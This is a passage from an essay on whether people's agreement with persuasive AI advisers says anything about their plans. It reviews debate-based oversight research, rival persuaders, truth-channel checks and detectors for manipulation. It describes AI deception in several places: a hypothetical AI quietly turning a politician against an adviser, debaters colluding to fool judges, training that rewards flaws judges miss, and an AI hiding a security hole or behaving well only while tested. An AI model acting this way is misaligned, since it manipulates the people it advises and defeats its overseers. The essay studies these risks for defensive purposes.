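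The donations also differ from the persuasion that worries Armstrong, because they changed the writer's options. Settling the bet as "yes" really became a better option once it meant money for charity. Similarly, if an AI paid the nurse's course fees and she then agreed to go, she might be right to agree. The problem for the persuasion criterion arises when talk makes a plan look better without changing it.

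*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, predicts that very capable AI systems will be able to persuade most people of things that are "slightly crazy", but not that 1 + 1 = 3. In its example, an AI wants a politician to believe that a trusted adviser is secretly undermining him, and tells him so in its usual helpful tone. Over the next month, his chief of staff mentions that the adviser has been absent, a think tank criticises the adviser's record and constituents send angry emails. All of this can be traced back to the same AI. When the politician asks for evidence against the claim, the AI gives him the weakest counterarguments it can find.

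He also remembers ignoring the AI's warning about an infrastructure bill, which led to $40 million of emergency repairs. The AI has told him many surprising things that turned out to be true, and he has no special reason to doubt this one. The author thinks that politicians who distrusted such a useful system would fall behind those who trusted it.

The post assumes that the AI is trying hard to deceive people and that nobody has taken precautions, so it describes a bad case. But it shows why people's resistance to absurd claims protects them so little. The nurse will never believe that she has no sister, but an AI that wanted her to sell her flat wouldn't need her to believe that. If she accepts 200 pieces of advice from it in a year and is right to accept 199 of them, the one bad piece may still be the advice to sell her flat.

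### What more power would change

A more persuasive AI might win over more people, persuade them of a wider range of claims, or change the advantage of truth, which is how much easier it is to get people to agree to good plans than to bad ones. The persuasion criterion depends on that advantage.

When an adviser reaches more people, its mistakes do more harm, but people's agreement is no weaker as evidence that a plan is good. Suppose an adviser can persuade people to accept 60% of good plans and 30% of bad ones, and half of its plans are good. If it advises 100 people on one plan each, 30 accept good plans and 15 accept bad ones. If it advises a million people, 300,000 accept good plans and 150,000 accept bad ones. Far more people are harmed, but two thirds of the accepted plans are good in both cases.

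Being able to persuade people of a wider range of claims isn't necessarily harmful either. A great science teacher can convince students of astonishing things, such as that time passes more slowly for a fast-moving clock, but still can't convince them of most falsehoods. The wider range becomes a problem when it includes false claims and bad plans that nobody could have persuaded people to accept before. If an AI could persuade anyone of anything, true claims would have no advantage over false ones.

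The next table shows how the advantage of truth can change as an adviser becomes more persuasive. It measures persuasive power by the odds of acceptance, which are the number of people who accept a plan for each person who refuses. If 60% accept, the odds are 1.5 to 1.

| Change in the odds of acceptance | Good plans accepted | Bad plans accepted | Likelihood ratio | Chance that an accepted plan is good |
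|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 30% | 2.0 | 67% |
| 10 times higher for all plans | 94% | 81% | 1.16 | 54% |
| 100 times higher for good plans, 10 times higher for bad ones | 99% | 81% | 1.2 | 55% |
| 10 times higher for good plans, no change for bad ones | 94% | 30% | 3.1 | 76% |
| 10 times higher for good plans, 10 times lower for bad ones | 94% | 4% | 23 | 96% |

If extra persuasive skill raises the odds of agreement equally for all plans, agreement becomes much weaker evidence that a plan is good. It also becomes weaker evidence when the skill raises the odds ten times as much for good plans as for bad ones, because agreement rates can't exceed 100% and the rate for bad plans gets closer to the rate for good ones. Extra skill leaves the evidence at least as strong only if it raises the agreement rate for good plans by at least as large a proportion as the rate for bad ones.

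An adviser can become worse at selling bad plans as it becomes more powerful, if its power comes from explaining things well. A good mathematics teacher finds it harder to get a false proof past her students at the end of the year than at the beginning, because she has taught them to spot mistakes. Similarly, an AI that taught the nurse enough about boatyards and their finances would make it harder for anyone, including itself, to sell her a bad plan.

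Aristotle wrote that what is true and better is generally easier to prove and more likely to persuade, and that people have enough natural capacity for truth to reach it in most cases. He wanted orators to be able to argue both sides of a question so that they could see the facts and answer unfair arguments, although he said they should not persuade people to do wrong. If he was right that truth has an advantage, and that advantage grows with the speaker's skill, the persuasion criterion would become more reliable as AI improved.

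But Aristotle also thought that when people decide wrongly, it is because those arguing for the truth argued badly. So on his own account, a better speaker on the wrong side can overcome the advantage of truth. The human speakers he knew differed in skill, but none was as far above the rest as an adult is above a child.

The experiments with current AI give little support to the idea that greater persuasive skill leads people towards the truth, since Claude's advantage over human persuaders in the quiz came mostly from persuading people to choose wrong answers. But the researchers had told Claude to persuade people, and an AI designed to teach them might do better.

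### An adviser that is sincere and wrong

An AI adviser could also be honest and well-meaning but mistaken. Suppose the nurse's adviser has thought carefully about how people should live but, because of an error in its reasoning, has concluded that working alone with one's hands is best for almost everyone. It tells her what it believes and why, so it would pass any test for lying. If it is persuasive enough to win her agreement whether or not its reasoning is sound, her agreement doesn't show whether the reasoning is sound.

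Human advisers often make mistakes like this, but they make different ones, and people who took other advice can show how things might have gone. An AI that advised nearly everybody could make the same mistake with all of them. The nurse's sister would have heard the same arguments, and so would the philosophers who might have found the flaw. Reaching more people doesn't change how strong one person's agreement is as evidence, but it may leave nobody to notice the mistake.

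Ideally, an AI would be very good at finding correct answers and very bad at persuading people of incorrect ones, especially when answers are hard to check. The usual training method tends to produce the reverse. For example, a developer who wanted to improve an AI's moral philosophy might have it write arguments, ask professional philosophers to rate them, and train it to write more like the highly rated ones.

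Suppose the AI writes 1,000 arguments, half of them sound, and the philosophers approve 80% of the sound arguments and 20% of the flawed ones. They have judged well, but they have still approved 100 flawed arguments along with 400 sound ones. The training rewards each approved argument equally, whether it is sound or flawed, and discourages the 100 sound arguments the philosophers rejected. The AI can then raise its score either by reasoning better or by making mistakes that philosophers are less likely to notice, and the ratings don't distinguish between the two. Better philosophers would approve fewer flawed arguments, but the mistakes that remained would be ones that even the best philosophers miss.

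Developers could ask the AI for proofs that a computer can check. This would help with claims that people can state precisely enough to prove, but someone would still have to choose the premises, and many moral disagreements are about premises.

A more direct method would be to penalise the AI whenever it convinced a judge of something provably wrong. The persuasion criterion depends on the AI rarely convincing people of false claims, and the penalty would target those successes. But developers could apply it only where they could prove the claim wrong, and would have to hope that the AI also became less convincing when it was wrong about ethics. The AI might also learn to argue badly during training to avoid the penalty. The writer who sketched this method in 2026 thought it probably wouldn't work, and was unsure whether it would reduce the risk or increase it.

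It may also be hard to make an AI wise without making it persuasive. One LessWrong writer had trouble imagining an AI that understood people well enough to defer to them properly and was superhuman at engineering or strategy, without also being superhuman at persuasion. Even if developers could build one, it might fail to convince people of its most surprising discoveries, including the correct ones.

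## Can opposing arguments or outside checks make persuasion informative again?

The nurse could bring in a second AI, just as persuasive as the first, to argue that she should stay. She would still follow whichever case convinced her, but each AI would have a reason to tell her what the other had left out.

### Two AIs and a judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed using a contest like this to train AI systems on questions that people can't judge unaided. Two systems answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A person decides which system gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each gains by exposing the other's mistakes.

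In their example, a traveller is deciding where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them has nothing left to say that could change the traveller's mind. The traveller hears only the line of argument that decides the choice, not everything there is to know about Alaska and Bali.

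The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this is true, a debater does best by being honest, because its opponent would expose any dishonesty. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show where the claim holds. In their version, both AIs choose their own answers and may agree, so neither has to defend a falsehood. Most debate experiments have instead told one side to argue for a wrong answer.

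A debate can settle questions that the judge couldn't work out alone. Suppose Alice says that there are 78,498 prime numbers up to a million, and also says how many there are up to 500,000. If her total is wrong, her count for the lower or the upper half must be wrong, and Bob says which. They split that half the same way, and after about twenty rounds they are arguing about one number. The judge only has to check whether that number is prime, and Bob can't win if Alice's counts are right.

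Complexity theory, which classifies problems by how hard they are to compute, gives a general form of this result. A judge who can only check answers found by someone else can handle problems in a class called NP. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can handle PSPACE, which covers every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. The original theory assumed that the honest debater had almost unlimited computing time. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed debates in which the honest side needs only a moderate number of steps, even against a dishonest side that can take vastly more.

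Irving and colleagues also ran a small test with pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that saw only six pixels of each picture. When those pixels were random, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing them, it sided with the honest one 88.9% of the time if the liar had to name its false digit at the start, and 74.4% if the liar could change its answer during the debate. The liar also couldn't misreport a pixel, which matters because, as Irving and colleagues remark, people can't usefully debate how a coin landed if the coin stays hidden.

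"AI Safety via Debate" describes several ways that debate could fail with human judges. Judges may side with whatever they already believed, or lose track of a long argument. One debater may be so much stronger that it can tell lies its opponent can't refute. A very capable AI might also talk a person into something dangerous, but the researchers doubted that it could do so in one short sentence, so the opponent would have a chance to warn the judge.

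If both AIs were unrestricted persuaders, the nurse might agree with whichever had spoken last. Irving and colleagues suggest detecting this by asking for the judge's opinion after each statement. If the opinion is still swinging back and forth at the end, the debate isn't working.

### Why rivals might reveal more

Economists have also studied when self-interested speakers reveal the truth. In 1981 Paul Milgrom considered a seller who can stay silent about a product's quality but can't lie about it. Suppose ten boatbuilding schools each know what share of their graduates are still in the trade after five years. The school with the best figure publishes it. The second-best school then prefers to publish too, because otherwise people would take it for one of the schools below it. The same reasoning applies to each school down the list, so people can conclude that a school that stays silent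 is the worst of the ten.

This works without a rival, but only if the nurse knows that the school has such a figure, can verify it, and assumes the worst if the school won't give it. She can do that for a statistic that every school keeps, but not for a letter that she has forgotten writing and her adviser doesn't mention.

A rival AI that wants her to stay makes her task easier, because it will find the letter and show it to her. Matthew Gentzkow and Emir Kamenica, who devised the example of a prosecutor persuading a judge to convict 60 defendants when only 30 are guilty, analysed competition between persuaders in 2017. A defence lawyer who can order further tests would ruin the prosecutor's plan. Each of the 60 has a 50% chance of being guilty, which is only just enough to convict. If the defence orders a test that identifies one guilty person for certain, fewer than half of the others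 are guilty (29 of 59), so the judge acquits all 59.

The prosecutor would then order a test of his own, and the two lawyers would keep ordering tests until the judge knew everything. Either lawyer can order an investigation that reveals the truth about everyone, which leads to 30 convictions. Since the defence wants fewer convictions and the prosecutor wants more, neither has to accept a result worse for their side than 30. If there were exactly 30 convictions but some of the guilty had gone free, the prosecutor could still gain by identifying them. The judge therefore ends up right about all 100 defendants instead of 70.

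Gentzkow and Kamenica found that adding competitors can't reduce what the listener learns if each competitor could reveal alone anything they could all reveal together. So the nurse's second AI would need the same access to her letters and the schools' records as the first. The two would also have to want opposite things. If the boatbuilding school runs one and her hospital runs the other, neither gains by mentioning an evening course in boatbuilding near her sister's house. In a debate like the holiday one, where the AIs choose their own answers, one could win by suggesting that course.

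### More persuasive debaters, more accurate judges

The theory also assumes a judge who draws the right conclusion from every honest result, so it can't show how well real people would judge. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested people and language models as judges. Each question was a hard one about a science-fiction story, with a right answer and a tempting wrong one. Two copies of GPT-4 Turbo with access to the story argued for different answers over three rounds, and the judges had not read the story. A program marked every quotation that matched the story exactly, and the researchers told the judges to trust only those quotations. For comparison, other judges questioned a single AI that argued for the right answer half the time.

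| Help the judge received | Accuracy of human judges | Accuracy of AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| One AI | 78% | 54% |
| Two AIs debating | 88% | 76% |

Since the debaters were equally likely to be on either side, 88% accuracy gives a verdict a likelihood ratio of about 7. People could also tell fairly well when their judgments were right. In debates that they only read, they were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and 94% of those answers were right.

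Khan and colleagues then made the AIs more persuasive by generating several replies and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. This made AI judges less accurate with a single adviser, as Armstrong's argument would suggest, but more accurate with two debaters. The two results are compatible, although the second looks like a counterexample to the claim that persuasive power makes agreement worthless.

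Khan and colleagues used the rating system from chess, and gave each model one rating for arguing the right answer and another for arguing the wrong one. When a model debates a copy of itself, the system predicts the judge's accuracy from the gap between these two ratings, d:

accuracy = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

If the rating gap d is 0, the judge is right half the time. A gap of 200 points raises that to 76%, and a gap of 350 raises it to 88%. The judge's accuracy depends only on the gap, so it would stay the same if extra skill raised both ratings by 500 points, whereas a single adviser with that much extra skill would win agreement to nearly everything. A debate therefore tests whether truth has an advantage when two equally good persuaders meet, rather than how persuasive they are. In Khan and colleagues' tournament, truth did have an advantage, and the gap grew as the debaters improved.

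The advantage depended partly on the verified quotations. AI judges did worse when debaters could only argue, and best when they could only quote, because any prose helped the side with the wrong answer. Khan and colleagues expect that without a check like this, the wrong side could invent a version of the story in which it was right. The debaters also had more information than the judges but were not cleverer, and developers had already trained them to be honest.

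The nurse's letters could serve as a text of this kind. If an AI claimed that she had never been happier than on the water, a program could confirm that she wrote it. But no such text exists for the next ten years of her life, so a program couldn't check an AI's predictions about them in the same way.

### Later experiments

More recent studies have found smaller benefits. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19. Half accepted the scientific consensus about the disease and half were sceptical. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after two copies of GPT-4o debated a claim, citing sources. Accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after a conversation with one adviser, which was equally likely to argue for either side.

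Their detailed figures show that a person's agreement with the single adviser was weak evidence that the adviser was right. After the conversation, people agreed with it about 84% of the time when it was right and 63% of the time when it was wrong, a likelihood ratio of 1.3. Answers that both accepted were right only 56% of the time, which made them less reliable than people's views before the conversation. Debate protected people who had started out right. Among those who accepted the consensus, 8.6% of debates turned a right answer into a wrong one, compared with 22.9% of conversations with one adviser. For sceptics, the advantage of debate over a single adviser was not statistically significant.

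Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used a stronger debater, Claude Opus 4.5, and ten scientific and technological topics that few people know about, such as mirror life. The debaters had no story to quote from, and about half of the judges began with a false belief about the general topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser made no significant difference. The improvement is real, but it only took the judges from somewhat worse than a coin toss to somewhat better. A verdict that is right 57.6% of the time has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.4. Combining several judges' votes, with some weighted more than others, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

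In a third study, the judges' accuracy depended heavily on who spoke first. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people read debates about detective stories in which one AI accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. People were right 63% of the time when the AI accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Averaged over both orders, their accuracy was hardly better than guessing, although the innocent suspects were the ones readers of the stories had found most suspicious.

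The team also rewrote one side's speeches to include longer arguments, professional jargon, logical fallacies or an early point that the speaker kept returning to. These tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not it was accusing the right person. The team tested only tricks that had already swayed at least one AI judge, so a typical trick may have less effect. The opponent's speeches came from the original debate and didn't point out the tricks, though an opponent in a live debate might have.

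People who explained their verdict with physical evidence were right 77% of the time, while those who didn't were right 46% of the time. This is only a correlation, but it agrees with Khan and colleagues' finding that quotations helped more than arguments did.

Comparisons with a single adviser may make debate look better than it is, because that adviser has to defend the wrong answer half the time and a real one might not. *Confirmation bias* mentions a tougher comparison, in which the judge reads a case for each side but neither side responds to the other. In one earlier study, this was the strongest alternative to debate. Some of the benefit of debate may therefore come simply from hearing both sides. The nurse could arrange that by asking the same AI for the best case against its own plan.

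Debate often fails to help AI models judge accurately. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, it raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4% but seemed to lower that of Claude Sonnet 4 from 85.3% to 79.0%. They also review two studies from 2022 in which short debates didn't help people answer questions about stories, and a 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues in which AI judges with access to the same information as the debaters didn't consistently do better with debate than alone. A 2026 study by Elasky and colleagues found a benefit only if the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

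The judge's ability seems to matter a great deal. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), more capable models judged debates better, while the debaters' skill made little difference because increases on the two sides cancelled out. But *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that all four oversight methods in the 2025 study succeeded less often the further the supervised system's ability exceeded its supervisor's. The 2025 study also assumed that the debaters would oppose each other, and notes that advanced AIs might cooperate to deceive the judge.

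Weak judges may be more accurate when models collaborate than when they compete. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their disagreement together. Compared with debate, this raised the weakest AI judge's accuracy by 6.3% on average but lowered that of two stronger judges by about 3%.

### A mistake that nobody can find

Even with a careful judge, the honest side can lose a debate when it knows that its opponent is wrong but can't say where the error is. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) takes an example from Beth Barnes, who described this "obfuscated arguments" problem in 2020. Suppose a number is the product of two primes, each 300 digits long. A computer can quickly establish that the number is not prime, but nobody can find its factors in a reasonable time.

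Alice claims that a large number is prime. She divides all the possible factors into a thousand ranges and says of each range that it contains no factor. Exactly one of these statements is false. Bob has to point it out to win, but neither he nor Alice knows which one it is. If he picks one at random, he will be wrong 999 times in 1,000, and the judge will see that Alice was right about the range he picked. Bob could refer the judge to a quick test for whether a number is prime, but a complicated forecast about someone's career may have no equivalent.

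In the method proposed in 2025, Bob gives the probability that each statement is true instead of having to find the false one. Alice then has to choose a probability that she thinks is wrong and argue about it. If Bob says 99.9% for every range, then by his estimates one of the thousand statements is probably false, which is enough to cast doubt on Alice's conclusion. She can't show which of his probabilities is wrong, because she can't tell which statement is false either. A debater therefore gains nothing from making an argument whose flaw it can't locate itself.

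The guarantee requires that a true claim have a stable supporting argument, meaning one whose conclusion doesn't change with small errors in the probabilities. Debate theory also tends to treat the human's answers to the small questions at the end as correct by definition. Zhang and colleagues note that real people may carry out a check badly, and they count such errors separately from failures of the check itself. Suppose a check passes 1% of false claims, but people carry out one check in ten badly and pass every claim when they do. About 11% of false claims would then pass, and the likelihood ratio of a pass could be at most about 9, instead of 100 for a person who made no errors.

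### Checks that don't depend on being convinced

In Armstrong's truth-channel design, an AI explains a subject to a person, who must then answer a random question correctly. The design doesn't use her agreement. Armstrong worked out the details by blocking ways to cheat. A second AI asks the question, but it may not examine her freely, because she might then carry a message between the two AIs without understanding it. It also gets no fixed list of questions, because the first AI could coach her for one. Armstrong would run the full procedure perhaps one time in a thousand. As long as the first AI can't tell which time that will be, it has a reason to explain things properly every time.

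He accepted that the design fails against an AI that overwhelms the person's independence, because such an AI could get her to give the right answer without understanding it. Her score would then measure the AI's knowledge, not hers, and the AI might have planted other ideas along with the answer.

Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) suggests a simpler version for the chatbots people already use. Researchers would test whether people answer questions about a topic better or worse after talking to an AI about related matters. If they do worse, the AI is probably misleading them, even if everything it says is true. The piece also proposes checking whether an AI contradicts itself when it talks to different audiences. This could expose an adviser that praises boatyards to one person and warns another against them, even if nobody knows which account is right.

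A computer that checks every step of a proof would reject a false theorem, even from an AI that could persuade any human of anything. Very little of the nurse's decision can be stated as a theorem, but she can check many of the adviser's factual claims. Suppose it makes 200 claims in favour of boatbuilding and ten are false. If she looks up twenty at random, she has about a two in three chance of catching at least one false claim. If the adviser suggests which twenty to look up, she will probably catch none. Random checks don't reveal what the adviser has left out, but a rival AI might. The rival could also make false claims, and random checks would help catch those.

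The nurse could also try the plan on a small scale, by taking a two-week course and renting out her flat instead of selling it. She won't learn in two weeks how her back will feel after nine years, and she may come home with different tastes. But no argument can keep a leaking boat afloat, so what she learns about the work won't depend on anyone's skill with words.

### Training AIs to spot manipulation

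Davidson (2023), in *Let's use AI to harden human defenses against AI manipulation*, proposes that developers train an AI, in a secure setting, to convince people of statements the developers already know to be true or false. The AI would be allowed to use manipulation if that works. A second AI would study the transcripts and describe the techniques in terms that people can understand. Developers would then train simple detectors to recognise those techniques, and use the detectors to warn people during debates or chatbot conversations.

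The transcripts would also show which techniques work much better for true statements than for false ones. Developers could directly increase the advantage of truth by rewarding AIs for using only those techniques. Each new generation of AI would go through the same process before release, so that the detectors would already have been exposed to its tricks.

Davidson doesn't expect this to work for a superintelligence, which might use techniques that no human could understand. He also accepts that a detector would miss some kinds of manipulation, such as when a speaker never says anything good about a group they want to harm. The nurse's adviser does something similar when it leaves out her patients. One commenter, Roger Dearnaley, compared the project to research that makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them. If the persuader found techniques that work on almost everyone, criminals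 and politicians would want them too.

Davidson also describes a form of cross-examination that would be impossible with a human witness. Suppose people suspect that an AI wrote a piece of code a certain way to create a security hole, not for the reason it gave. They can copy the AI as it was just before it wrote the code, and give the copy the same task in a program where writing it that way would create no hole. If the copy writes the code differently, the stated reason was probably false.

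Someone could run the same test on the nurse's adviser by making a copy believe that the boatbuilding school pays it no commission, then seeing whether it still recommends the school. This tests how the adviser chose the plan, which provides nearly all the evidence about the plan when an AI can persuade people to agree to anything. The test requires access to the AI's earlier state, which the developer has but the nurse doesn't. An AI that recognised the test could also behave well until it ended.

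### Questions with no answer key

In the comments on Davidson's post, Wei Dai asked whether the plan would work for philosophy, which has no agreed answers to train a persuader on. If some tricks work only in philosophy, training detectors on other subjects would not cover them.

Similar gaps affect the other methods. The truth channel needs someone to mark the answers, and the debate experiments described here all used questions with known answers. Irving and colleagues themselves thought someone could easily believe that debate works for telling a cat from a dog in a picture but still doubt that it works for complex moral questions.

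Lukas Finnveden replied to Dai that people could learn which habits of reasoning work well on questions where answers can be checked against reality, then apply those habits to questions where they can't. He thought humans became able to do philosophy this way, since evolution favoured people for succeeding at practical tasks and not for being right about ethics. A detector trained on factual disputes might therefore catch bad arguments about how to live. Dai found it plausible that this would help, but equally plausible that philosophical reasoning is partly a separate skill, in which case some of what it requires would not carry over from factual questions.

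Finnveden's suggestion seems right for tricks that don't depend on the subject, such as a false choice between two options. If the adviser told the nurse that she must either build boats or waste her life, a detector could flag the false choice without any account of the good life. It is much less clear what a detector should do if the adviser argued, without any recognisable trick, that she has given her sister enough. Someone would have to label that argument sound or unsound before training a detector on it.
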